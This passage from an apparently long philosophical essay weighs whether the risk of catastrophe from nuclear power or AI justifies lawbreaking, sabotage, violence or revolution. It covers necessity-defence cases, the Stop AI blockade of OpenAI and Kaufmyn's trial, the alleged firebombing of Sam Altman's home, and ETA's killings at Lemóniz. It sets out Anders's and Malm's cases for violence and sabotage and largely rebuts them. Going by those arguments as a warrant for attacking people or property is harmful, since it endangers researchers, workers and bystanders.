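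The example suggests an argument that avoids Dworkin's objection. Each person has a claim that others not expose her to a serious chance of death without her consent. A majority may decide how to pursue the common good, but it can't give up that claim for her. So if a technology exposes people to such a risk without their consent, they still have a complaint after the vote. Resistance to the technology would then raise a question of justice, which the majority's approval would not settle.

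As it stands, the argument would also condemn driving, since every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk without asking them. Robert Nozick, who defended very strong individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), saw that nobody could live a normal life if every risk required permission. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable rule, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic can pass this test because it kills fewer than one person in 8,000 each year in the United States, and pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

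It is much harder to argue that a large chance of extinction works to everyone's advantage. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that opponents of AI often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 20%. If that figure is even roughly right, the risk is beyond any ordinary agreement to share risks. But people who want to build advanced AI often think the chance is far smaller and expect the technology to cure diseases, so they would say that building it does work to everyone's advantage. The factual disagreement that troubled Rawls therefore arises here too, over whether the risk is large enough to need consent.

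It is also less clear than it was under segregation that the majority is wronging the minority. White voters who supported segregation put a burden on black citizens that they did not bear themselves, whereas legislators who allow a reactor or a powerful AI system usually endanger themselves and their own children too. A citizen who lost the vote then seems less like a victim of the majority than like someone who disagrees with it about a risk they share. Foreigners and children have a better complaint, because they had no vote. So do people who bear the risk while a company's owners take most of the profit.

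Stopping a technology also affects people who have not agreed to it. A patient with an incurable disease might live if AI research continued, and she never consented to a delay. The usual answer is that it is worse to expose people to death than to fail to rescue them. That seems right in most cases, though it will not satisfy the patient.

The consent argument is fairly convincing for large risks, and it weakens Dworkin's claim that such matters are entirely for the majority to decide. But a valid complaint does not automatically give someone permission to break the law. She may be entitled to an explanation, a warning, compensation or a say in the decision. Whether she may also block a road depends on what else she could do and whom she would harm.

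### Delmas's duty to resist

Candice Delmas goes further than Rawls or Dworkin in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She argues that people are sometimes obliged to resist injustice and may have to do so by uncivil means, such as secret or evasive lawbreaking. She takes the reasons philosophers usually give for obeying the law and argues that each can also require disobedience.

She gives four reasons. If people have a duty to support just institutions, they should also correct an institution that does wrong, for example by leaking information that officials have improperly kept from the public. If fairness requires people to do their share in a cooperative scheme, it also forbids them to profit from a scheme that exploits or harms others. She also holds that political membership includes a commitment to everyone's dignity, which can require people to resist when their own community violates it.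 Finally, people have a Samaritan duty to help others in serious danger if they can do so without sacrificing too much, so someone might have to hide a fugitive slave or help an endangered migrant cross a border.

The Samaritan duty fits catastrophic risk best. If people should help one stranger in danger, they presumably shouldn't ignore a danger to millions. The duty to support just institutions also gives a good defence of an engineer who leaks a reactor's safety files. She shows the public evidence that the company has hidden, so the majority can make a better decision without having to accept her estimate of the risk.

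But Delmas wrote mainly about oppression, where the victims already exist and can describe what is happening to them. A Samaritan duty applies to evident danger, such as a child drowning in front of a passer-by, and informed people disagree about whether AI will kill people on a vast scale. Delmas also argues that people who engage in uncivil disobedience should respect others' basic interests, including their lives and bodily safety, and choose the least harmful course that could achieve their goal.

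Critics have asked who is entitled to start resisting. Victims of oppression usually suffer most when resistance provokes a crackdown, so arguably they should decide when to resist. On that view, resistance is primarily a right of the victims, and outsiders should be slow to claim a duty to act for them. With a danger to all of humanity, the activists are among the potential victims, but so is everyone else, and the others have not asked for help. Delmas accepts that her view requires a lot of judgement from people. They must work out which injustices are real and which of many possible responses is appropriate. She thinks they should do this in discussion with others, which is good advice for anyone convinced of a catastrophe that most people don't expect.

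### The necessity defence

A person who breaks the law to prevent a disaster can plead necessity in court. The defense is old and sensible. Few people would want to punish a hiker for breaking into a cabin to survive a blizzard.

In April 2026 the California Court of Appeal explained how narrow the defence is, in an opinion available as Animal Legal & Historical Center's *The People v. Wayne Hansen Hsiung* (2026). A defendant has to offer evidence that:

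- he acted to prevent a significant evil;
- he had no adequate alternative;
- he did not create a greater danger than the one he avoided;
- he believed in good faith that the act was necessary;
- this belief was objectively reasonable; and
- he did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

If he has no substantial evidence for even one of these, the judge can refuse to tell the jury about the defence.

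In 2018, the animal rights activist Wayne Hsiung joined several hundred others at a California egg farm, where some of them entered barns and removed chickens they thought were sick. He had consulted a veterinarian, complained repeatedly to the authorities, and carried a law professor's written opinion that the action was legal. The appeal judges held that this preparation counted against him. The necessity defense is for emergencies, and they did not think that people who had trained in advance and timed their action to coincide with a conference were responding to one. They also doubted that he had run out of lawful options, because he could have made a sworn complaint to a magistrate, who might then have ordered a search.

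The judges compared him with people California courts had treated more leniently. One was a prisoner who escaped because other inmates were about to sexually assault her. Another was a homeless man who slept in a park because he had nowhere else to go. Both faced harm within hours, and neither was trying to change public policy.

Rawls wants protesters to appeal to the majority for a long time and then break the law openly, with fair notice, but a judge may treat that patience and planning as proof that there was no emergency. An act that only draws attention to a catastrophic risk is also hard to call necessary, because it does not itself prevent the danger. An act that shut down the technology would be easier to call necessary, but it would also take the decision away from the majority.

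Courts have been strict about lawful alternatives too. In *In re Weller* (1985), California judges rejected a necessity plea from people who had trespassed at a nuclear missile plant, because they had not shown that they lacked an adequate alternative. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court went further and ruled that necessity is never available to people who break one law to protest another law or policy, partly because they can always petition Congress. By that standard, an alternative counts even if it has almost no chance of working. In September 2026, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were sceptical about whether anyone could sue to stop an AI catastrophe before it happened. Even if no one can, opponents of AI can still lobby and vote.

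Judges have a good reason for this caution. If juries could acquit anyone who sincerely feared a disaster, one jury could overrule a legislature's decision about nuclear power and the next jury could decide the opposite. The imminence rule is harder to defend. The test should be whether this is the last chance to prevent the harm, and with some technologies that chance could pass years before anyone dies. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, does not require imminence for the defence. But it excludes cases where the legislature has plainly decided against the defendant's choice, so people who block a licensed reactor would probably still lose.

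The judges in Hsiung's case did give protesters one new argument, which applies to crimes that require a particular intention, such as trespass with intent to interfere with a lawful business. They held that Hsiung should have been free to tell the jury he honestly believed necessity made his actions lawful, because that belief, though mistaken, could show that he lacked the criminal intention. They reversed two of his three convictions. According to *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026), the state's attorney general objected that "a belief in necessity is now a defense". By July 2026 both sides had asked the California Supreme Court to review the case.

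### A reactor, a chimney and a pipeline

In October 1977 protesters stood at the gate of the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant to stop workers from restarting the reactor after refuelling. The trial judge did not let them argue necessity, and the court convicted them of trespass. In *State v. Warshow* (1979) the Vermont Supreme Court agreed with the judge. The majority held that the dangers of radiation and nuclear waste were long-term, and that the chance of an accident was too speculative to count as an emergency. A concurring judge added that legislators had already weighed the risks of nuclear power and chosen to permit it. One judge dissented because he thought a jury should have heard the protesters' proposed evidence that faults in the cooling system could cause a meltdown soon after the reactor started.

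The dissent seems right on this point. The protesters were trying to prevent a specific event at a specific plant, and the restart gave them a deadline, which is about as close to an emergency as a dispute over a reactor can get. Vermont Yankee ran until 2014 without a meltdown, but this is weak evidence that they were wrong, since even a reactor with a 20% chance of disaster would probably have survived.

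Protesters have had more success when a jury did hear their evidence. In 2007 Greenpeace activists climbed the chimney of the Kingsnorth coal power station in England and began to paint a message to the prime minister. Six of them stood trial the following year for causing about £30,000 of damage. They relied on a rule in the Criminal Damage Act that excuses people who damage property to protect other property in immediate need of protection. This defence is more generous than necessity because it depends largely on what the defendants honestly believed. James Hansen, a leading NASA climate scientist, testified for them, and the jury acquitted all six. They could also show imminent danger more easily than the Vermont protesters, because the power station was emitting carbon dioxide every day and they did not have to predict an accident.

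In Boston in 2018, thirteen people who had obstructed work on a gas pipeline planned to argue necessity before a jury. Shortly before the trial, prosecutors reduced the charges to civil infractions, so there was no jury. Judge Mary Ann Driscoll let the defendants explain why they had acted, then found them not responsible by reason of necessity. The decision did not bind other courts, and the company had already built the pipeline.

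Neither acquittal shows that the law has become more favorable to such protests. People remember these cases because they were unusual, and judges can prevent similar results by controlling what jurors hear. Prospect reported that an English judge, Silas Reid, told environmental protesters not to mention climate change as their motive until after the verdict. One protester disobeyed, and Reid jailed them for contempt of court. He said he did not want jurors to consider the case in moral rather than legal terms.

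### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

On February 22, 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI went to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, where Guido Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door. KQED recorded him saying that they had a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to their lives. He then sat down in front of the door with others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years.

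OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused. The police cited them, and the chain was off the door soon afterwards.

The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so it delayed little or no work on AI. In Dworkin's terms it was therefore persuasive in effect, even though Stop AI spoke of physically preventing the company from building its systems. It also had most of the features Rawls looks for. The protesters acted in public, explained their reasons and hurt nobody. Before her trial, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she was "willing to accept the consequences".

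She was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to plead necessity and had subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about the dangers of AI. A judge quashed the subpoena in December 2025. When the trial began in 2026, the court had not yet decided whether to allow the necessity defence.

The obstacles were the same ones that had defeated Hsiung a few weeks earlier. Kaufmyn had said in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". Even a danger that close is not an emergency as California's courts use the word, and keeping a door locked on a Saturday would have done little to prevent it. The protesters had also planned the action, and the police had offered them a lawful place to continue it.

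The jury did hear about the danger from Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who testified for the defence. He argued that companies should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees if they continue to develop more capable AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. He also said it was more unreasonable to let private companies create such risks for profit than to do what Kaufmyn had done.

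In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four counts, which CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) listed as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. IBTimes UK reported that she had argued that her actions were necessary and that the jury rejected this. The press accounts do not make clear what the judge told jurors about necessity. If he instructed them that it could be a complete defence, they decided that the blockade was not necessary, but they may never have had to decide this if he only let them consider her beliefs as evidence of her intentions. The ruling in Hsiung's case made her beliefs relevant to at least the second charge, which was the same kind of trespass as in that case.

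Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment concerns, Mishaan said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026). Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail on the remaining three charges. Each day served counted as two, so she had to serve seven, starting on August 14. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. The article mentions no appeal against the conviction.

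Kaufmyn may have been the first person to serve a jail sentence for protesting against AI. Several news outlets described her as probably the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had already spent time in the county jail in December 2025, after police arrested him for allegedly violating a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

The sentence was mild for someone who had faced up to a year, and Dworkin would probably have approved. He thought officials should consider lawbreakers' moral beliefs when deciding how to punish them, even if those beliefs were wrong. It is less clear whether Kaufmyn persuaded many people. Only Gazetteer SF sent a reporter to the press conference that opened her trial, and the jury found her guilty. Her imprisonment did attract international coverage, and Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* included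 a statement she made from jail. She warned that AI might kill everyone, but she also objected to its use in war and surveillance and to the loss of jobs. Some of those harms are easier to present as injustices than a disputed chance of extinction.

After the trial, Kaufmyn said the group had begun demonstrating outside City Hall and hoped to win over the city's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

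## Can the threat of catastrophe justify sabotage or violence?

Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI did the company very little harm. Some people who think a technology could kill everyone find such a mild response absurd, and ask whether they may wreck the machines or attack the people who build them. Few philosophers have publicly said that they may. The best known is Günther Anders, a German Jew who fled the Nazis and campaigned peacefully against nuclear weapons for three decades before he changed his mind.

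### Günther Anders's state of emergency

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Anders (1986), in *State of Emergency and Self-Defense*, set out his case as a conversation with an imaginary interviewer. It can be put in six steps:

1. Nuclear weapons could kill everyone alive and prevent anyone from being born afterwards, and nuclear power stations are part of the same threat.
2. People under threat of death have a natural right to defend themselves, which takes priority over the law.
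3. Those who prepare this destruction, or merely accept the risk of it, count as attackers.
4. Arguments, fasts and peaceful demonstrations cannot stop them.
5. People may use violence in self-defence as a last resort, if their goal is a peace in which nobody needs it.
6. So, for as long as the danger lasts, people may use violence against those responsible for it.

Most people accept something like the second and fifth steps when an armed man breaks into a house. Anders defended the third and fourth by comparing nuclear leaders with Hitler. Few people now condemn the Germans who tried to kill Hitler, and peaceful marches would not have stopped him. Anders thought leaders with nuclear arsenals were even more dangerous, because they could kill far more people.

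Anders arrived at this position gradually. According to *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True* (Costello, 2014), he first wanted protesters to obstruct access to nuclear sites, then to sabotage the sites, and finally to act against the people who ran them. He came to favor the last partly because he thought companies could easily replace damaged equipment.

Public figures replied in the collection *Gewalt* ("Violence") (Anders, 1987). Eckhard Wittulski, an Anders scholar whom Costello cites, called the response "Pavlovian". Whether or not the respondents agreed that there was an emergency, they focused on the word "violence" and paid little attention to the reasoning that led up to it. Their reaction is understandable, because West Germans had lived through more than a decade of killings by the Red Army Faction, a far-left group. In July 1986 the group murdered Karl Heinz Beckurts,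 a nuclear physicist and Siemens executive, and his driver, Eckhard Groppler.

Some scholars read Anders less literally. Christian Dries thinks Anders wanted readers to notice the machinery that makes mass killing possible, as people in an occupied country might study their occupier. But "I take nothing back!" was the title of an interview Anders gave shortly before he died in 1992.

The fourth step is the weakest. Anders lived in Vienna, and Austrian voters had rejected the country's only nuclear power station in a 1978 referendum. Costello argues that Anders was by then too old and isolated to see how much the movement had achieved, and that he counted any unfinished fight as a defeat. The comparison with Hitler also fails. Hitler intended to kill millions of people and had abolished elections. Ronald Reagan, whom Anders grouped with Hitler, wanted to deter a war and had to leave office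 in January 1989. In December 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to scrap the missiles that West Germans had protested against.

Another objection comes from Anders's own argument. He begins by arguing that nuclear war can't serve any purpose, since "the means destroy the ends", but he doesn't consider whether political murder might also destroy the ends of a peace movement.

### Malm's case for damaging property

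Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, defends a much narrower position in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He argues that climate campaigners had lobbied and marched peacefully for decades while companies kept building pipelines and coal plants. He wants mass protests to continue but thinks some activists should also sabotage new fossil fuel projects and luxuries that cause high emissions.

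Malm accepts that destroying property is a kind of violence, though he considers it far less serious than violence against people, because a machine can't suffer. He rules out attacks on people and on things that poor people need to live, even if those things run on fossil fuels.

His historical examples include the struggle against apartheid. In 1961, after the South African government had banned the African National Congress, Nelson Mandela and others formed an armed wing that began with sabotage. Mandela told the court at his 1964 trial that they had chosen sabotage because it did not involve loss of life. Black South Africans had no vote and no legal way to organise, so it is hard to name a lawful route they had not tried. Even this campaign did not stay limited to attacks on property. In 1983 the armed wing bombed a street in Pretoria, and 19 people died.

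Climate change also suits Malm's argument unusually well. A coal plant does some harm every day it runs, so someone who stops it for a month prevents a month's emissions, provided other plants don't make up the difference. Stopping a nuclear reactor for a month prevents harm only if it would have had an accident that month.

Even against fossil fuels, sabotage has often achieved little. Malm writes admiringly of Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, who damaged equipment on the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the American Midwest in 2016 and 2017. They injured nobody and confessed publicly. The pipeline began carrying oil in June 2017 anyway, and judges later sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison and Montoya to six.

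### Who may be harmed in self-defence?

Philosophers who study self-defence begin with liability. A person is liable to defensive harm if, through his own actions, he has lost his right not to be harmed in that way. In the American philosopher Jeff McMahan's influential account, this happens when someone is morally responsible for a threat of unjustified harm. A man who aims a loaded gun at a stranger is liable, so the stranger does not wrong him by knocking him down.

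An engineer at a nuclear plant is a much less obvious case. She may believe, on good evidence, that the plant is safe and that her work makes it safer. McMahan thinks people with innocent intentions can still be liable. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian, and holds that she is liable because she chose to drive knowing that it carried a small risk. Many philosophers reject this conclusion. If McMahan is right, the engineer might be liable too, but so might many other people.

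Seth Lazar raised this problem in a 2010 paper about killing in war. If a small amount of responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed, then most civilians are liable, since they pay for the army and often vote for the war. If it takes a lot, then many soldiers are not liable either. Opponents of AI face the same dilemma. Researchers contribute to advanced AI, but so do investors, electricians, and the more than a billion people who use it. An ordinary researcher contributes very little to the danger and may not believe in it. A standard loose enough to make her liable would probably include many of the protesters' relatives too. The case for liability is stronger against a chief executive who privately expects a disaster and goes ahead for the money. But even someone who has lost some of his protection against harm keeps the rest unless harming him is necessary to stop the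 threat.

Liability matters less for damaging property than for harming people. Owners have a right to their equipment, but they can be compensated if it is wrecked, unlike someone who is killed. A hiker caught in a blizzard may shelter in someone else's cabin even if the owner has done nothing wrong. A catastrophe could therefore justify damaging innocent people's property in circumstances where it could not justify injuring them.

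The rule that a threat must be imminent is too strict here for the same reason as in the necessity defence. A captive whose kidnapper says he will kill her on Friday may fight her way out on Tuesday if that is her only chance. So Anders could reasonably say that people need not wait until the missiles are in the air. But the captive knows who plans to kill her and when, and no one else can intervene. A government, a court, or the company itself could still intervene at many points between a new AI model and human extinction.

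Force must also help to avert the threat. In a 1989 paper, the philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished harming someone to remove an obstacle he presents, as in knocking down the gunman, from harming him to use him for some further purpose, as in killing a scientist to frighten other scientists. The second kind of harm is much harder to justify because it treats the victim as a tool. Costello writes that Anders wanted to frighten people who refused to imagine the danger for themselves. A right of self-defence does not cover this kind of intimidation.

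Proportionality alone can't justify violence, even though almost any harm is small compared with the end of humanity. It limits harm that already meets the other conditions, and it can't make a person liable to be harmed. If eight billion people are at risk, an act that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million saves 80 lives on average. This reasoning would permit nearly any cruelty to anyone, which is a good reason to distrust it. An act that raises the chance by the same amount kills 80 people on average, and nobody can measure changes this small or tell which way they go.

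Some sabotage could meet these conditions. Suppose an engineer discovers that a reactor's cooling system will fail. The operator has ordered a restart tonight, she can't reach the regulator, and she can prevent the restart by breaking a part. She seems justified in breaking it, because she has direct evidence of a specific danger and can prevent it without putting anyone at risk. A campaign of sabotage against an industry is different, because the saboteurs would have to keep causing damage for years and their success would depend on how companies, voters and the police respond.

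Sabotage can also hurt people the saboteur never considered. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay for people who fear extinction from AI, points out that hospitals and emergency services share data centres and cloud providers with AI companies. Damaging this equipment could kill patients, so it would be misleading to call it just an attack on property.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

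Early on April 10, 2026, a Molotov cocktail set fire to a gate at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. No one was hurt. Less than an hour later, a 20-year-old Texan, Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there.

The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that a Texas man charged in a Molotov cocktail attack had travelled to California to kill the head of an AI company (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). According to court documents, he feared that AI would cause human extinction (Fortune, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

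Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and pleaded not guilty on May 5. Federal prosecutors have separately charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reported that a judge ordered him held until trial as a danger to the public. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Ward said in July that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that he was then due back in court on August 19 for a preliminary hearing.

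Stop AI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which all campaign against the dangers of AI, condemned the attack. PauseAI wants a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, and the Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology.

### Yudkowsky's argument from law and futility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, responded that month with an essay called "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction". He opposes violence even though he expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it.

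Yudkowsky begins by distinguishing lawful from unlawful force. In a state that works well, force comes from a few known sources, such as the police, and people can avoid it by following rules they can learn, though those rules may be very unjust. A person who pays his taxes knows that he won't be shot for not paying, but he can't know what will provoke a stranger with a private theory of who deserves to die. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that would confine the most advanced AI chips to supervised data centres. If a country built an illegal data centre and diplomacy failed, other states could destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. He wants that threat to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

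His second argument is that attacks could not prevent extinction even if they were permissible. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would find jobs elsewhere, and other companies would buy the chips. If one scientist fails to make a discovery, another will probably make it a few months later. A ban in one country would still leave everyone exposed to superintelligence built in another.

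This makes AI different from many other causes. Preventing a coal plant from opening reduces emissions a little, even if every other plant stays open. But Yudkowsky writes that if 5% of AI research stopped, everyone would die slightly later, rather than 5% fewer people dying. Anders had shifted his targets from machines to people because he thought machines were easy to replace, but Yudkowsky argues that people are easy to replace too.

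Attacks would also do political damage. Yudkowsky notes that some people who want faster AI development have taunted their opponents for not being violent, which suggests they expect violence to benefit them. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that frightened companies might stop admitting outside auditors and treat worried employees as security threats. Governments might move decisions about AI into secret defence agencies, and China might refuse to deal with a movement it associated with terrorism. The essay offers no data for these predictions, and it omits the best case for the other side because its author feared being quoted out of context. The predictions are still plausible, and they matter a great deal to people who think only a treaty can save them.

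One objection readers raised to Yudkowsky's essay is that states can be lawless too. Officials sometimes use force arbitrarily, and in the English Civil War Parliament fought Charles I in the name of laws he was violating. These examples show that force isn't legitimate just because a government uses it. But Parliament was an old institution with members, rules and a claim to represent the country, and it could negotiate and order its soldiers to stop. A person who attacks an executive at night has no such institution behind him, and a bad government doesn't make him easier to predict. A worldwide ban would also need states to enforce it, even if some of them behave badly.

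Other readers said that a small delay might be worth having. If negotiators needed one more year to finish a treaty, an extra six months could matter. Yudkowsky's claim that everyone would die slightly later is true only if nothing useful happens in the meantime, and that assumption is too strong. However, an attack would have to delay the research more than it delayed the treaty. If it set the treaty back by a year and the research by a month, it would leave the world worse off.

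A commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* asked why it discussed attacks on researchers but not on equipment, which can take longer to replace. This is a fair criticism of the argument that attacks fail because their targets can be replaced. It doesn't affect the other arguments against violence, since governments that regard AI as vital to their security would guard the equipment and rebuild it, probably with less outside scrutiny.

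The most serious objection is that futility is the wrong reason to condemn murder. Someone who is told only that killing an executive won't work may decide to look for a more important victim. Yudkowsky denies that he would approve of terrorism if it worked. He has referred critics to his older essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", where he argues that people tend to convince themselves that some harmful act would serve the greater good, and should therefore follow rules against such acts even when breaking them seems right.

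The ethics of defensive harm provides a more direct objection to violence than futility does. An AI researcher does not lose her right to life by doing legal work that she believes is beneficial, even if her death would slow the technology. If others would replace her, harming her would not remove the threat. Her replaceability would not excuse her if her work really is wrong, just as a prison camp guard can't defend himself by saying that someone else would have taken the job. The argument that violence is futile is still worth making, because a person who already thinks he is morally right may not listen to any other. But it depends on facts that can change, and at least one violent campaign may have helped to stop a dangerous technology.

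### Lemóniz

In the 1970s the Spanish utility Iberduero began building two 900-megawatt reactors at Lemóniz, on the Basque coast near Bilbao. Many local people opposed them, and in July 1977 well over 100,000 people marched through Bilbao in protest. ETA, an armed group that wanted an independent Basque state, attacked the site for the first time that December.

| Date | Event | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
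| December 1977 | ETA attacks a police post guarding the site | An ETA member, David Álvarez Peña, who died of his wounds |
| March 1978 | ETA bombs the plant | Two workers, Andrés Guerra and Alberto Negro |
| June 3, 1979 | Police fire during an anti-nuclear protest in Tudela | A demonstrator, Gladys del Estal |
| June 13, 1979 | ETA bombs the plant again | A worker, Ángel Baños |
| January–February 1981 | ETA kidnaps the chief engineer and kills him a week later | José María Ryan |
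| May 1982 | ETA shoots Ryan's successor | Ángel Pascual |

Construction at Lemóniz had stopped by February 1982, when the reactors were almost complete, and the plant never produced electricity. The Socialist Party won that year's national election, and in 1984 its government imposed a moratorium on new nuclear plants throughout Spain.

There is some evidence that ETA closed the Lemóniz plant. The bombings heavily damaged it and delayed construction. The government let several other unfinished reactors open, including Vandellós II and Trillo I, which began commercial operation in 1988. If Lemóniz had kept to its schedule, it might well have been running before the Socialists took office.

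But the moratorium also stopped two reactors at Valdecaballeros, in western Spain, where ETA had killed nobody. Spanish planners had overestimated how much electricity the country would need, and the utilities had borrowed heavily to build plants. At Lemóniz, public doubts about safety and disagreements between the Spanish and Basque governments had already slowed the project. Any of these problems might have been enough to end it. Austria also completed a nuclear plant but never opened it, and nobody was killed to bring that about.

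The killings may also have weakened the opposition, because lawful opponents of the plant now had to explain why they wanted the same outcome as Ryan's murderers. When ETA kidnapped Ryan, a large crowd took to the streets of Bilbao to demand his release, and after the group killed him, Basque workers held the first strike against it.

ETA most likely delayed Lemóniz until a government with its own reasons for cancelling the plant did so. This is a judgement, since we can't know what would have happened without ETA. The case is enough to refute the claim that violence never achieves anything, but not Yudkowsky's claim about AI, because ETA needed to stop only one plant, which could not move abroad. Spain and neighbouring France both went on using nuclear power.

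The killings fail the moral tests regardless of what ETA achieved. Ryan was a prisoner when ETA killed him, so he threatened nobody. Guerra, Negro and Baños were building a legal power station, and all three died in attacks on the plant itself. Their deaths are a reason to doubt Malm's view that saboteurs can damage property without harming people.

The campaign also probably saved no lives. Spain's other reactors of the same general type have run for decades without killing members of the public in an accident. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. Running 80% of the time, the two reactors would have produced about 12.6 terawatt-hours a year. Generating all of that electricity from coal would have caused roughly 300 deaths a year. The real number was probably much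 lower, since Spain needed less electricity than its planners expected, but even a small fraction of 300 deaths a year would soon exceed the number of people ETA killed at Lemóniz.

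## Could a technological danger justify overthrowing or suspending constitutional government?

The ministers who cancelled Lemóniz had won an election. Opponents of a dangerous technology may instead face a government that will keep building it, and may conclude that they have to overthrow the government first. Or a government that sees the danger might suspend elections, courts or rights to deal with it. Philosophers have argued about revolution for centuries, mostly with tyrants in mind. The recent debate about suspending democracy to prevent a catastrophe is mostly about climate change.

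### Locke's trustees

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argues that people set up a government to protect their lives, liberties and possessions, and that it holds its power on trust. If it betrays that trust, the power returns to the people, who may create a new legislature. A ruler can betray the trust by putting his own will in place of the law, stopping the legislature from meeting, or rigging elections. Legislators can betray it by taking absolute power over people's lives or giving that power to someone else.

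The last of these could apply to a dangerous technology. A government that let a company build a machine it expected to escape human control would arguably be giving away power over everyone's lives. Locke also says that people need not wait until they are in chains, because they have "not only a right to get out of [tyranny], but to prevent it".

But Locke did not think bad decisions alone amounted to a betrayal. He expected people to put up with great mistakes and many unjust laws, and to rise only when a long series of abuses had shown most of them that their rulers had a design against them. He thought anyone who tried to start a revolution earlier deserved to fail. A government that has honestly misjudged a risk has no design against its people, so Locke's theory better supports revolt when rulers know about a danger and hide it, as Soviet officials did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

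Locke's argument gives very little support to revolution in a working democracy. Citizens who think the government has betrayed them can vote it out if they are a majority, and if they aren't, they can't claim to be the people taking back their power. The hardest case is when the majority has turned against a technology but expects a catastrophe before the next election. Even then, legislators in most parliamentary systems can remove a government in a day with a vote of no confidence, and mass protest may push them to do it. Revolutionaries would rarely be faster, because they would have to control the army, the ministries and the laboratories before they could stop anything. If the government cancelled the election or faked the result, the country would no longer be a working democracy, and Locke's argument would apply in full.

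### Anarchy and private will

Thomas Hobbes thought that almost any government was better than none. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on revolution, Allen Buchanan explains that this view requires only that a few people want to dominate the rest. Without a government to restrain those few or a way to identify them, peaceful people have reason to attack first. Locke worried less because he thought social habits would keep some order after a government fell. Buchanan thinks the risk varies from country to country, and complains that philosophers have usually guessed at it. Modern weapons strengthen Hobbes's case, since a government that collapses today may leave warheads or virus samples unguarded.

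Immanuel Kant thought a right to rebel was a contradiction, because it would make the people both subject to the state and sovereign over it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*. If the people and the state disagreed, nobody would have the authority to judge between them. This objection does not depend on predicting that rebellion would lead to anarchy. Some scholars also read Kant as arguing that only the existing state can act on behalf of everyone, so revolutionaries impose a private will on other people, however good their intentions. On this reading, a group that seized power to close virus laboratories would be imposing its private will on everyone who wanted them kept open.

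Kant did allow citizens to criticise the government in public, their representatives to refuse to fund it, and individuals to disobey orders that conflicted with "inner morality". He also held that people must obey a new regime once a revolution has succeeded. He thought the French Revolution had begun lawfully, because the king gave up his sovereignty when he summoned the Estates General.

Buchanan replies that under an extreme tyranny, action without authority may be the lesser evil. He first imagines a place with no government, where everyone lives in fear and a group has the means to restore order. No election or other procedure exists that could authorise the group. He thinks its members may still use force to create order if they meet certain conditions:

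- they are likely to succeed in making everyone physically safe;
- they use the least coercion that will work, and use it fairly;
- they help to build institutions that could give someone legitimate authority; and
- they publicly commit themselves to give up power if those institutions choose someone else.

He argues that the worst tyrannies are enough like this for the same reasoning to apply. But he would still require rightful authority wherever people have a way to confer it, and citizens of a democracy can do so by electing someone. So his argument permits revolution against a tyrant but not against an elected government that tolerates a dangerous technology.

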